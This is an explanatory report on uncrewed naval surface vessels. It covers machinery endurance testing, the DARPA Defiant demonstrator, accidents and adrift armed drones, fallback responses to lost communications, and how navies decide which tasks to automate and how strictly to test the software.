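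The number of attempts each team made also matters, but the Navy did not report it. An engine with an MTBF of 720 hours would have a 37 percent chance of passing a single test, but a 75 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The last team's testing ran for 78 days, from 19 June to 5 September 2024, which is more than twice the 34 days needed for 820 hours of running. The team may have spent the remaining time on installation and inspection, or on failed runs.

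A test on land also leaves out the ship's rolling, the salt air and the effects of fuel being shaken in the tanks. But the Navy was not relying on the 720-hour test alone, because manufacturers have service records for similar engines on crewed ships. Those records are most useful for assessing sudden faults, and the test is most useful for assessing problems that build up when nobody services the engines.

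The Navy gave machinery testing as one reason for delaying its first purchase of a large USV from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024) quotes the Navy as saying the delay was necessary to avoid settling requirements, designing the ship and testing the machinery at the same time.

Congress repealed and replaced the 2021 provision on 18 December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) prints the new text, which applies to both medium and large USVs. The Navy can now award the contract before the demonstration, provided the contract requires one of at least 720 continuous hours without maintenance or repair. Until the Navy secretary certifies that the demonstration succeeded, the Navy cannot accept the vessels or make financing payments above 80 percent,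 or 90 percent for small businesses.

The new test can still take place on land. It must cover "any of" two systems, the main propulsion (including its fuel and oil) and the electrical generation and distribution. Read literally, the law would allow a builder to test only one of them, though the vessel needs both.

According to Seapower, a House proposal to modify these requirements is meant to increase "industrial base participation". More companies can compete if they don't need a tested engine to win a contract. But the Navy may then learn that the machinery is unreliable only after it has paid most of the bill, when it will be harder to withdraw.

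The 720-hour rule should apply to the 30 medium USVs that the Navy ordered in September 2026, unless a later defence act changes it. Candidates had to complete a separate 26-hour run before the order. Gassler and Trinque (2026), in *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, told a Senate subcommittee that the Navy was also considering vessels that contractors would own and operate. It is less clear how the rule would work for those, because its main sanction is that the Navy refuses delivery, and the Navy might never take delivery of a vessel it only hires.

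### Defiant, a ship with no room for a crew

DARPA's No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) programme covered the whole vessel instead of one engine. Its demonstrator, USX-1 Defiant, is 180 feet long, weighs 240 tonnes without fuel or cargo, and has no bunks, galley or passageways. *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* gives the goal as up to a year at sea without human intervention. To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a year, even a single machine with no spare would need a mean time between failures of about 83,000 hours.

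Leaving out the crew's spaces makes the hull narrower and simpler. TWZ's *Crew Optional Designs Could Be Barred By Law From Navy’s Drone Ship* reports that the Navy expects such designs to be cheaper and easier to build in quantity. Captain Matt Lewis, who managed the Navy's uncrewed vessel programme, said that allowing for people aboard adds requirements, cost and complications. In December 2025, Congress required the first vessels of the Modular Attack Surface Craft programme to be purpose-built to run without people. The Navy cancelled that programme a few months later and chose instead to buy medium USVs that companies had already developed.

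It may be worth keeping a few bunks on early vessels so that engineers can ride along. They can repair a fault, note its cause and continue the trial, which lets the navy learn about later faults on the same voyage. On Defiant, the first serious fault may end the trip. But unless the engineers record every small adjustment, the navy may underestimate how much the vessel depends on them.

Defiant's trials have been short compared with its goal. Naval Technology (2025) reported plans for a demonstration at sea that would begin that spring and last several months. The ship set out in September 2025 and covered more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days, from Port Angeles, Washington, to Port Hueneme, California. There, with nobody aboard, it received water through a refuelling hose to rehearse refuelling. It then sailed another 1,000 miles and reached Long Beach at the end of the month.

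Engineers then spent the winter making changes to improve its reliability. Defiant returned to the water in February 2026, and on 27 March DARPA reported that the ship was in final acceptance trials for improved navigation and machinery control software. The five-day passage is the longest for which DARPA has given a duration, and a year is 73 times as long.

Defiant's power system is still changing. MarineLink's *Arc to Supply Power Management, Electrical Systems for USV Defiant* (2026) reported in November that the company Arc would supply a new electrical system. It is meant to isolate faults by itself and let operators start high-voltage equipment remotely, which used to take a technician. The article puts the ship's endurance at up to 90 days, a quarter of DARPA's figure. Both figures describe intended endurance. Replacing parts is normal for a demonstrator, but hours run with the old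 electrical system are weak evidence about the new one.

### What happened when the US Navy cut its crews

The US Navy has more experience running ships with too few engineers than running ships with no engineers aboard. It planned a core crew of 40 for its Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship that entered service in 2008, with contractors ashore doing much of the maintenance. The Navy later added 10 sailors, and in 2016 it moved to crews of about 70, including the specialists who operate the mission equipment.

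The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied the first of these ships, USS Freedom, after its 2013 deployment to Singapore. Even with the larger core crew, sailors averaged about six hours of sleep a day against a Navy standard of eight, and the engineers got less. The ship also lost planned days at sea to mechanical problems. In January 2016 another ship of the type, USS Fort Worth, was put out of action for months after its crew ran the gears without enough lubricating oil. Software that stopped the gears from turning without oil pressure could have prevented this, so the episode supports adding automation as well as people.

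The Navy also cut crews on several classes of older ships between 2003 and 2012 to save on pay, a policy it called "optimal manning". In May 2017 GAO reported that maintenance costs had since risen, and that for most classes the increase was larger than the saving on personnel. Navy officials blamed smaller crews, longer deployments and other factors, and the ships were also ageing, so GAO's figures don't isolate the effect of the cuts. Neglected maintenance is still a plausible cause, because rust that sailors have no time to treat becomes a bigger job for a shipyard later.

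GAO also found that the Navy based crew sizes on an unrealistic working week. The standard allowed for 81 hours on duty, but a 2014 Navy study had found sailors on duty for 108, which left about eight and a half hours a day for sleep, meals and everything else. Planners had cut crews faster than they had reduced the work, so the remaining sailors worked longer hours.

An uncrewed vessel has no sailors to make up for that kind of mistake. If its designers underestimate the maintenance, the work waits until the vessel reaches port or something breaks. Defiant's designers are trying to remove the work itself. The planners of optimal manning mostly did not do this, so the older record doesn't prove that uncrewed ships will cost more to maintain. But it does give a navy good reason to count the hours of work in port before estimating the savings. If 30 vessels each spend 30 days at sea and then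 need five days of servicing, a vessel will come in almost every day, and the navy will need berths, parts and technicians for about four at a time.

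## What happens when an uncrewed vessel fails or loses contact?

Even a well-maintained vessel will sometimes break down or lose its radio link, and an uncrewed one has nobody aboard to drop an anchor, rig a tow or warn other boats away. What happens next depends on how soon someone can reach it and on its fallback response, which is the set of actions its designers programmed for such cases.

### Two accidents off California

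The US Navy was demonstrating autonomous boats in a test off California in July 2025 when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Dawn, *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the stalled boat from the footage as probably a Saronic Corsair. The other looked like a GARC, a 16-foot boat made by BlackSea Technologies, and seemed to continue on its course afterwards.

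On 23 June, a few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the uncrewed boat's engine came on. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said that the boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on" but did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent it. The Maritime Executive attributes the command to a person, though the Navy did not say so.

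One unnamed person with direct knowledge gave the fullest explanation, telling Reuters that both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error. These included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. A software fault may explain why the first boat stopped in July, but not why the second one hit it. The published accounts do not establish whether the second boat failed to detect the stationary boat, detected it but did not turn, or was under the control of someone who did not react.

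Missing safeguards are easier to identify than causes. In June, the engine could start while the boat was on a tow line. If the towing crew had first removed a key or turned off the battery switch, neither an operator's slip nor a software fault could have started it. In July, ordering every boat to stop as soon as one stalled might have prevented the collision, if the moving boat was still responding to orders.

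The Navy halted the June activity for a safety stand-down and said it was adding safety procedures, but did not describe them. Dawn reports that after the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, indefinitely paused an almost $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the autonomy software suppliers. The pause does not establish that L3Harris's software caused either accident, and the company defended its product's safety.

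### Armed drones adrift

Several drones found adrift or out of control in 2026 were more dangerous because they carried explosives. Schrijver's *A 'Wandering Cossack' in the Mediterranean* (2026) describes how fishermen on the Greek island of Lefkada found a black USV in a coastal cave on 7 May, with its engine still running. They towed it to the port of Vasiliki. It had three detonators, according to MarineLink's *Fishermen Find Ukrainian-Made Naval Drone in Greek Island Cave* (2026), and about 70 kilograms of explosives, according to Nyheter24's *Havsdrönare dök upp i Grekland* (2026). Analysts disagreed about the exact model. Ukraine apologised after Greece formally protested.

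How the drone got there is less clear. A maritime security source told Reuters that it could have drifted off course after a signal failure or been part of a shipment of drones. The leading theory in ot.gr's *Investigations Into Lefkada Sea Drone Continue* (2026) was that it was on its way to attack a tanker carrying Russian oil in breach of sanctions. If the drone did lose contact, its running engine suggests that it did not shut down as a result.

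On 5 June another armed boat reached the Romanian port of Constanta. Ukraine's navy said it had lost control of the boat because of Russian jamming and had warned Romania. Russia denied responsibility. The boat was caught in a floating pollution barrier about three nautical miles inside the harbour entrance, according to The Maritime Executive's *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta* (2026). On its last stretch it passed through a gap 60 feet wide, a surprisingly precise route for a drifting boat. The authorities evacuated the port, and the boat blew itself up about four hours after they learned of it, according to MarineLink's *Maritime Drone Self-Detonates in Constanta Port* (2026). Butun (2026), in *Ukraine claims drone ended up near Romanian coast after Russian jamming*, cites Romanian media reports that it exploded during an inspection after it was brought ashore. Nobody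 was hurt.

Self-destruction can be a sensible fallback for an armed boat in empty water, since it keeps the boat out of enemy hands and removes a hazard to shipping. But an explosion near an oil terminal would be dangerous, and a timer that starts when contact ends would set off the charge wherever the boat was.

In the third case, on 20 August, no government claimed the drone. At 06:28 a merchant ship reported a small USV near the Neptun Deep gas project, about 80 nautical miles east of Constanta, according to Antena 3's *Dronă navală de atac a Rusiei, la câteva sute de metri*. Romania asked Ukraine about it through a recently created direct channel, and Ukraine said the drone was not Ukrainian. MarineLink's *Romanian Fighter Jets Destroy Marine Drone Near Neptun Deep Project* (2026) reports that several hundred people were working on the platform. An F-16 hit the drone with cannon fire,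 and a ship's crew then finished destroying it.

The defence minister said the boat contained explosives, and Romania's president blamed Russia. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton also thought it was probably Russian, according to Digi24's *Drona maritimă de lângă Neptun Deep*, but he saw no impact fuses on the bow and suggested it might have carried rockets or aerial drones. From a distance, the Romanians could not safely assume that the boat was inert, although it looked inert and gulls were standing on the hull. At Constanta, by contrast, the owner had warned them. A navy that loses an armed boat can reduce the danger by telling nearby countries where it was heading and what it carries, even if it would rather keep the mission secret.

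### From lost signal to recovery

For merchant ships, IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* defines a fallback response as the actions and procedures for entering a predefined fallback state, staying in it safely and recovering from it. A vessel enters that state when it can no longer stay within its operational envelope, which describes its capabilities and limits. The code defines a vessel as in an "unsafe state" if it is outside the envelope and has not reached the fallback state. The code does not apply to warships, but a navy could use the same definitions.

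Suppose an uncrewed survey boat is crossing a bay at 20 knots and exchanges a short message with its control centre every 10 seconds. The only sign that it has lost contact may be that messages stop arriving. If one message in 20 fails at random, a boat that reacts after three failures in a row, or 30 seconds, will have a false alarm about once a day. If it waits for six, it will have one about once in 20 years, but by the time it reacts to a real loss of contact it will have travelled some 600 metres.

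Real dropouts last longer than this calculation implies, because the same wave, headland or jammer can block many messages in a row. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes frequent, long losses of contact on a test boat used by the Royal Navy and Plymouth's marine station, during which onboard software took over. An owner should base the waiting time on dropouts measured on the actual route. While it waits, the survey boat should keep avoiding traffic, and it can slow down. At 5 knots it covers only about 150 metres a minute.

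A boat that loses contact should also try another link, such as a satellite terminal, a short-range radio or a relay through a nearby boat. The boat at Constanta had a Starlink terminal and antennas on both sides of the deck, yet its operators lost control of it. A spare link gives little protection if it shares a power supply with the main link or if the jammer covers both frequencies. An uncrewed boat must also check that new commands come from its owner, since an enemy might jam the real link and then offer a false one.

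If no link works, the boat needs something safe to do. Christensen and colleagues limit their automatic response to holding position or making one short, pre-approved manoeuvre, which the operator can override immediately. The response never changes the voyage plan. This limit works well for a gap of a minute or two, but jamming can last for hours, and then the boat has to hold position, continue or go somewhere else.

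A vessel that loses contact can go back the way it came, where the link worked before. This uses fuel, though, and a naval boat that always heads for home can lead an enemy to its base. In *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025), a design proposal for autonomous ships, the vessel instead goes to the nearest safe pickup or repair point. A backup processor with simpler software monitors the main one. If the main processor stops sending data on time or issues a dangerous command, the backup cuts the main processor's power, takes over the vessel and messages the control station. Simpler software is easier to test, but the backup can recognise a dangerous command only if its own traffic data is right, and if both processors use the same radar, they can miss the same boat.

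Other ships need a warning well before the boat selects where to go. The boat can broadcast its position and condition, and the control centre can call the coastguard. Under the collision regulations, a vessel that cannot manoeuvre as required shows two red lights at night and two black balls by day. A boat that has lost its radio link but can still avoid traffic should not use these signals, because they mean that a vessel can't get out of the way.

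The boat may regain contact while it is already responding to the loss. It should discard any commands that built up during the gap, because conditions may have changed since the operator sent them. An old order to speed up might arrive after another crew has taken the boat in tow and cause the same result as in June 2025. The operator should check the boat's position, engines and surroundings before taking control again.

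If the engine has failed too, somebody has to fetch the vessel. According to *IMO MSC 111 Explained*, IMO's safety committee agreed that emergency towing arrangements should apply to autonomous ships of any size. They should be activated remotely or automatically where there is no other quick method. Otherwise, with no crew on the ship to pass a line, a tug's crew may have to put someone aboard while it rolls.

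### Why stopping can be dangerous

A car that stops after a failure is not necessarily safe, since it may have stopped in the fast lane. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a paper on remotely driven vehicles, distinguishes a "minimal risk condition", which a vehicle reaches in response to a failure, from a safe state. A minimal risk condition may still carry more risk than people would accept.

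A stopped ship also drifts. If wind and current push it at 2 knots, it reaches rocks 3 nautical miles away in 90 minutes. If a tug needs three hours to arrive, the ship has to stop at least 6 nautical miles from danger. To hold its position, it needs fuel, a working engine and a reliable position fix, any of which it may have lost. Anchoring works only where the water is shallow enough, and an anchor can damage cables or pipelines.

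In heavy weather, a ship without power tends to turn side-on to the waves and roll. In a traffic lane, other ships have to steer around it, but another uncrewed boat may fail to, as in the July 2025 collision. A stopped vessel is also easier to capture. Greek fishermen towed an armed drone into port, so an enemy could do the same with a patrol boat and study the drone's software, regardless of who legally owns the vessel.

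The right response therefore changes during a voyage. The MASS Code uses the term "voyage phase" for a part of a voyage with recognisably different surroundings or operations. A navy might choose these responses:

| Where the vessel is | Possible first response | Where the same response could be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour channel | Move to a chosen spot beside the channel and stop | In a storm, where it needs power to face the waves |
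| Traffic lane | Keep moving with the traffic, then leave at a safe point | In a harbour, where it would run out of room |
| Open ocean | Slow down, face the waves and keep trying the links | In a traffic lane, where faster ships come up behind |
| Near an enemy coast | Leave quietly towards friendly water | Among merchant ships, which need a warning |
| Refuelling behind another ship | Stop the transfer and move clear | In a narrow channel, where it could run aground |

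The vessel needs an accurate position to select the right response. If the fault is a false position, the vessel may use the open-ocean response in a harbour. Operators could reduce this risk by setting the next response themselves at the end of each phase, while they still have contact, but a vessel likely to face long periods of jamming will sometimes have to change the response without them.

The US Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026) lists details that a port's Coast Guard commander may want to discuss with civilian operators before they operate in American waters. These include an after-hours contact and procedures for lost communications, propulsion failure, salvage and recovery. The guidance is not binding, though the commander can restrict operations that look too risky. It excludes government vessels on non-commercial service, so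 the Navy has to set its own requirements.

### One fault, many boats

Suppose that each of 30 boats has a 1 percent chance of breaking down on a mission, independently of the others. On average 0.3 boats break down per mission, and the chance that ten or more do is negligible. Suppose instead that the boats never fail separately but share a fault with a 1 percent chance of stopping all 30. The average is still 0.3, but the whole fleet breaks down on one mission in 100.

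A faulty software update is an obvious way for this to happen. The usual precaution is to install each update on a few boats first. If a bad update stops a boat on one day in ten, a week's trial with three boats has an 89 percent chance of revealing it. Installing the same update on the whole fleet at once would stop about three boats on the first day. A trial in calm water with good reception would miss a fault that appears only under jamming, so the trial should include a deliberate loss of contact. Each boat should also keep the previous version and be able to restore it without a link.

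Buying boats from several makers makes a single fault less likely to stop every boat, unless they all run the same autonomy software. But a mixed fleet has more connections between different companies' products, and Reuters' source blamed poor communication between software systems for the accidents off California. A navy has to test these products together as well as testing the individual boats.

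False satellite signals can also mislead a whole fleet, but the boats can detect them by comparing their positions. A single transmitter sending false signals tends to make every receiver in range calculate the same position. If radar shows two boats 500 metres apart while GPS puts both at the same point, the GPS positions are wrong. This check fails if the boats cannot exchange data, or if an attacker uses a more elaborate arrangement of transmitters. It also does not give the boats' true positions. To find those, they need radar images of the coast, depth soundings or an estimate from speed and heading.

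Fallback responses can cause trouble when every boat uses them at once. If jamming sends 30 boats to the same pickup point, they may arrive close together with nobody controlling them. Giving them separate destinations, routes and departure delays would reduce the risk of collisions and the number of boats calling the operator at the same time when contact returned.

### When the controlling ship is lost

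A ship that controls several drones is another single point of failure. After Seahawk's deployment with the Theodore Roosevelt carrier group in October 2026, Shephard Media asked who commands the drones if their "mothership" goes down. The Straits Times, citing Leidos, reports that personnel from the carrier had operated Seahawk during that year's RIMPAC exercise. Blueconomy's *La Marina americana manda per la prima volta una nave senza equipaggio* lists the carrier's escorts as the cruiser USS Chosin and three destroyers, any of which might be a candidate to take over. The US Navy has not said publicly how command would pass, so we can compare the options only by reasoning about how each would work.

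Handing control to an escort keeps it with people who are nearby and know the group's plans. A destroyer's crew controlled Seahawk at RIMPAC in 2022. The escort would need a compatible control station, trained operators, the right security codes and up-to-date information on what the drones were doing. Its crew would also have more work during an emergency. If four ships control three drones each and one ship sinks, an escort that takes over all three of its drones would have six to control. Sharing them among the three surviving ships would leave each with four.

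It is harder to decide whether the controlling ship is gone. It may have sunk, lost an antenna or stopped transmitting to hide from the enemy. If an escort takes over too soon, two ships may send conflicting orders. Confusion over a one-sided transfer of steering contributed to the John S. McCain collision. But if both ships had to agree to a transfer, an escort could not take over from a ship that had sunk.

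A time limit on control avoids this deadlock. The controlling ship might have to renew its authority every few minutes, and if it stayed silent for 10 minutes, the next ship on an agreed list could take over. At 15 knots, a drone would travel 2.5 nautical miles in that time. An enemy might detect the renewal transmissions. A ship that expects to go silent could arrange in advance for a limit of several hours, but if it then sank, its drones would have no controller until that limit expired.

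A control centre ashore is less likely to be lost in the same attack and can keep spare operators, but it depends on long-distance links, which the enemy may be jamming too. A command and its reply take about half a second through a high-orbit satellite. That delay hardly matters when ordering a new route, but it makes it harder to steer by hand close to another ship. The shore team may also not know where the escorts are about to turn. The team is therefore better placed to bring a drone home across open water than to keep it in formation during a battle.

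Continuing on the last orders is the only option that works with no link at all, but those orders can go out of date. A drone told to stay two miles from the carrier may follow an old course into another ship's path, and one told to stay close to a ship that is now sinking may run among survivors in the water. Movement orders should therefore have an expiry time and a next destination. Permission to use weapons needs separate limits, because a drone may sail safely for hours on orders that no longer justify an attack.

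A navy could combine the options. The drone would first move clear of the lost ship while still avoiding traffic, then accept control from the next escort on the list or, failing that, from shore. If neither made contact before the drone's orders expired, it would go to an agreed meeting point away from shipping. A carrier group could rehearse this by having the controlling ship go silent without warning the escorts and timing how long the drone sailed before anyone took over.

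## How do operators decide which tasks to automate?

Before anyone can design a fallback response, someone has to decide which tasks the vessel will do by itself. The oldest method is to compare people with machines. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what each does better. According to the list, people are better at judgement and improvisation, and machines are better at speed, force and repetition. Frizell and Weir think the list is still broadly right. But it treats each task separately and leaves out how automating some tasks affects the person who does the rest. By Fitts's list, a machine should steer a cruise ship across open water because holding a course is repetitive. The list gives no reason to expect that the officers would then stop checking the ship's position, as they did on Royal Majesty.

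### Test the effect on people first

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split tasks into four stages and proposed a procedure for choosing how far to automate each stage. The designer proposes a degree of automation, then asks whether it would reduce the workload of the people involved and whether they would still understand the situation, keep checking the machine and keep their skills. If not, the designer changes the proposal and asks again. Once the effects on people are acceptable, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be.

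Suppose a designer wants software to avoid collisions on a USV while a remote operator watches. Automating the search for other ships passes the first test easily, since people are bad at watching a nearly empty radar screen. Automating the choice of turn does worse, because operators who no longer choose tend to lose track of the traffic. The designer might therefore have the software propose a turn and wait for approval. This does poorly on the second test, because if the link drops, the boat holds its course towards the other ship while it waits for an answer. As a compromise, the software could ask for approval early in the encounter and turn the boat itself if no answer has arrived by the time the other ship is within a set distance.

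The procedure puts the questions in a sensible order but sets no threshold for an acceptable answer. The first test, of how automation affects people, also covers less when no one is watching, because it then applies only to whoever has to take over later. The decision therefore depends mostly on how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be.

### Say where the automation may run

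Software that steers safely in open water may be unsafe in a harbour, so owners also need to decide where and when it may steer. The operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars, is the stated set of conditions under which an automated function is designed to work. The operational envelope in the MASS Code is a similar concept that applies to a whole ship.

Here is an invented example for a 12-metre survey boat entering a harbour at 8 knots, with an operator available ashore.

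| Condition | Software may steer if | How the boat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Place | It is in the marked channel, outside the breakwater | GPS, compared with radar distances to the breakwater |
| Visibility | It can detect a small boat at 1,100 metres | Cameras, radar and the harbour's weather report |
| Wind | Below 20 knots | Wind sensor |
| Waves | Below 1 metre | Motion sensor |
| Traffic | No more than five vessels are within a mile, and none is towing | Radar, cameras and ships' identification signals |
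| Radio link | The operator's station answers within 2 seconds | Timed test messages |
| Equipment | Both steering motors and the radar work | Self-test before entry |

If any condition fails, the boat slows and calls the operator. If nobody takes control within 60 seconds, it moves to a chosen spot beside the channel and stops.

The visibility limit depends on how fast people can respond. If the survey boat is travelling at 8 knots and another boat approaches at 12, they close at 20 knots, or about 10.3 metres per second. If the operator needs 60 seconds to take over and 45 seconds to turn clear, the gap shrinks by about 1,080 metres in that time. At 4 knots, the survey boat would need only about 860 metres. The Trondheim ferry experiment suggested that even 60 seconds may be too little for a safe takeover.

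Narrow limits make the software easier to test, but they reduce the hours it can run alone. Six of the seven conditions can change from day to day. If each held 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold 74 percent of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because strong winds and high waves tend to occur together, but the owner would still need someone on duty for approaches outside the limits.

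A boat also can't check a condition that nobody thought to write down. Every condition in the table might be met during a swimming race across the channel. Harbour staff and local skippers therefore have to supply some of the list, and it should grow as trials reveal conditions it missed.

### How strictly to test the software

The US military safety standard *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) helps developers decide how thoroughly to examine software. Engineers usually rate a hazard by its severity and probability. For software, the standard replaces probability with the software's degree of control, because the probability that a particular software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and can't be estimated from past data.

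Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing on the software rules, describes how the developer starts with a hazard, decides how much control the software has over it, and reads an index from a matrix. The index runs from 1 (most rigorous) to 5 (no safety testing).

| Software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic harm | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acts, and nobody can reliably step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
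| 2. Acts, but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows a warning that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Issues a command that someone or something else must complete, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Informs an operator, who need not act to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Harm is catastrophic if it could include a death or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could include a permanent partial disability, three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. Index 1 requires analysis of the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. Index 2 requires all of this except code analysis, and index 3 also leaves out design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety testing.

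Software that steers a medium USV around other ships could cause catastrophic harm, because a collision could kill a fishing crew. Even in empty water, the harm would be catastrophic if the Navy could lose the whole vessel, since each costs about $40 million. The software is in category 1 if nobody can step in and category 2 if an operator has time to do so. The index is 1 in both cases, so the developer must still examine the code if a supervisor is added.

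A display instructing an operator to turn immediately is also category 2, even though the software doesn't control the rudder. This makes sense after the Patriot shootdowns, in which a false label on a display was enough to get people killed. To reach index 2, the developer would have to make someone or something else complete each turn and add independent backups.

Supervision does change the index when the possible harm is smaller. If a small boat runs in a closed test area and the worst outcome is a $2 million loss, the software has index 1 without an effective supervisor and index 2 with one. But the supervisor counts only if they have time to act, so an owner who gives the same operator five more boats could move the software from category 2 to category 1 even though the code stays the same.

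The standard also ranks safeguards in order of preference: removing the hazard, changing the design, adding engineered devices, providing warnings, and using procedures and training. For catastrophic or critical hazards, developers should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. A switch that keeps the engine off during a tow therefore ranks above an instruction telling the operator not to start it.

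The standard does not ban untested software. If a developer skips the work for index 1, the programme manager has to record a high risk and either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. Who can accept the risk and who can refuse to certify the result matter as much as the matrix. The standard binds a contractor only when the contract calls for it.

The Pentagon issued Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E in September 2023. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, it mainly added requirements on reducing harm to civilians, and she does not list the software matrix among the changes. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists Change 1 as the current version. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a Pentagon briefing, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a fuller revision, version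 F, would follow if the department approved it.

*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method for civilian assessors, a risk tool that the European Maritime Safety Agency commissioned for autonomous ships. It rates the worst outcome, how well the safeguards would work, and how often the ship meets the conditions that make the hazard possible. Unlike the American matrix, it covers the control centre in detail, including what information operators need and whether they can respond in time.

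### What supervision is worth

An owner may still want to know whether paying someone to watch a vessel is worthwhile. An expected-cost calculation can help, though every number in this example is invented. Call it an event when another ship comes close enough that the software has to respond. Suppose the software mishandles 2 percent of events, each mishandled event costs $20 million, and a supervisor catches 70 percent of those. The saving is:

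saving per hour = events per hour × 0.02 × $20 million × 0.70

Supervision saves $560 an hour near a port, where there is one event every 500 hours, and $28 an hour in open ocean, where there is one every 10,000 hours. If a supervisor costs $150 an hour, supervision is worth paying for near the port but not in open ocean. It breaks even at about one event every 1,870 hours.

One operator could watch ten boats in open ocean for $15 per boat-hour, less than the $28 saved by catching 70 percent of events. But the ten boats together would have an event only about every six weeks, so five operators sharing the work around the clock would each see fewer than two a year. They seem unlikely to still catch 70 percent, though catching 38 percent would cover their cost.

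The result is also sensitive to the 2 percent error rate. If that figure came from 2 mistakes in 100 trial events, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.24 and 7 percent.

| True share mishandled | Saving per hour near a port | Saving per hour in open ocean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24% | $67 | $3 |
| 2% | $560 | $28 |
| 7% | $1,960 | $98 |

On these assumptions, a hundred trial events are enough to decide the open-ocean case but not the one near the port. *MIL-STD-882E* treats this kind of failure rate as too hard to estimate. An owner can still use the calculation to find out which number matters most and measure that one better.

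A supervisor can also cause accidents. If the supervisor wrongly overrides the software in one of every 200 events it was handling well, and each wrongful override costs $20 million, the saving near the port falls from $560 to $364 an hour.

Deaths are the most serious omission. An owner could put a price on them, as governments do when deciding which roads to improve. But the owner would save the wages while other people's crews bore the risk. Averages also hide rare failures that hit many boats at once. Suppose a faulty update has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of wrecking ten boats worth $20 million each. That adds only about $2 to the cost of each boat-hour, but a navy that loses ten boats in a day may have to abandon a mission.

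Some limits apply regardless of cost. The duty to keep a proper lookout still holds when a lookout costs more than the expected damage, and no saving exempts a commander from the rules on using force. An owner should apply those limits first and compare costs only among the options that remain.

### How British designers have approached it

Frizell and Weir, writing for the British engineering company BMT, propose a simple rule for highly automated warships. Either a person stays in control with the machine's help, or the machine does a complete task and nobody expects a person to step in if it fails. The designer therefore asks whether the ship could tolerate a failure. A pump with a spare can run unattended, but navigation in a crowded strait probably can't.

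Their rule is harder to apply to an uncrewed vessel, because keeping a person in control means steering by radio, and the link may fail. Another option is a boat with stated limits and its own fallback response, which can leave the channel and stop without needing a person to step in at the last minute. But Frizell and Weir also warn about adding a second layer of automation to recover from failures of the first. If the second layer fails too, the person takes over later, when the damage is worse.

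Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) took a more flexible approach in Intelligent Ship, a three-phase project on how officers could work with many AI programs at once. The project did not aim to cut crews. Tate and Cooke's *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* describes a framework from the last phase with three options: the machine decides, the machine and the person share the decision, or the machine only advises. The choice depends on the time available, the risk and the complexity. The team went through an air-defence scenario looking for moments when decisions became too fast or too complicated for the existing arrangement.

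This is a useful way to find problems before building anything. It doesn't settle whether a machine or a person should make decisions that are both urgent and dangerous, such as whether to fire at an approaching aircraft. The urgency is a reason to automate such a decision, but the danger is a reason to leave it to a person.

*Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) describes an exercise from an earlier phase in which military advisers played the captain, warfare officers, watch officer and engineer during a simulated blockade in the English Channel. The AI programs worked separately in some runs and exchanged data directly in others. When the programs were linked, the advisers felt less rushed, but they seemed to understand the situation less well and to be less inclined to trust the automation.

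There were only five runs, with few officers and little training. The linked runs came first, so practice may explain some of the difference. Cooke and Tate call the results indicative, but the results do agree in direction with the experiments that Onnasch and her colleagues combined.

In the trials, officers also kept asking each other aloud whether the programs were doing their jobs, because many programs gave little sign of it. Sometimes an officer couldn't tell whether a program had no answer or was still calculating. Designers could easily add a message that distinguishes the two, which would spare operators some guessing without changing the degree of automation.

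Operators may decide many cases on cost before they consider human performance. Tate and Cooke think the highest achievable level of automation will probably be unaffordable, and that simple rules or people will remain good enough for many tasks. Simple rules also need less work on cyber-security and safety approval.

### Buying what passes at sea

The US Navy left more of the choice to companies when it bought its medium USVs. *All About the Navy's MUSV* (Collins, 2026) reports that seven companies entered vessels for tests at sea between June and October 2026. A company whose vessel met the requirements and passed would receive $15 million and qualify for production. The Navy ordered 30 vessels in September, before the tests were due to end.

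Such a competition lets a navy judge working boats instead of paper designs, and Rebecca Gassler, the official in charge, wanted to avoid a year of prototyping. But a test has to resemble the later job, and the 26-hour run on a single input shows little about a harbour approach or about how the vessel behaves when its operator is busy with five other vessels.

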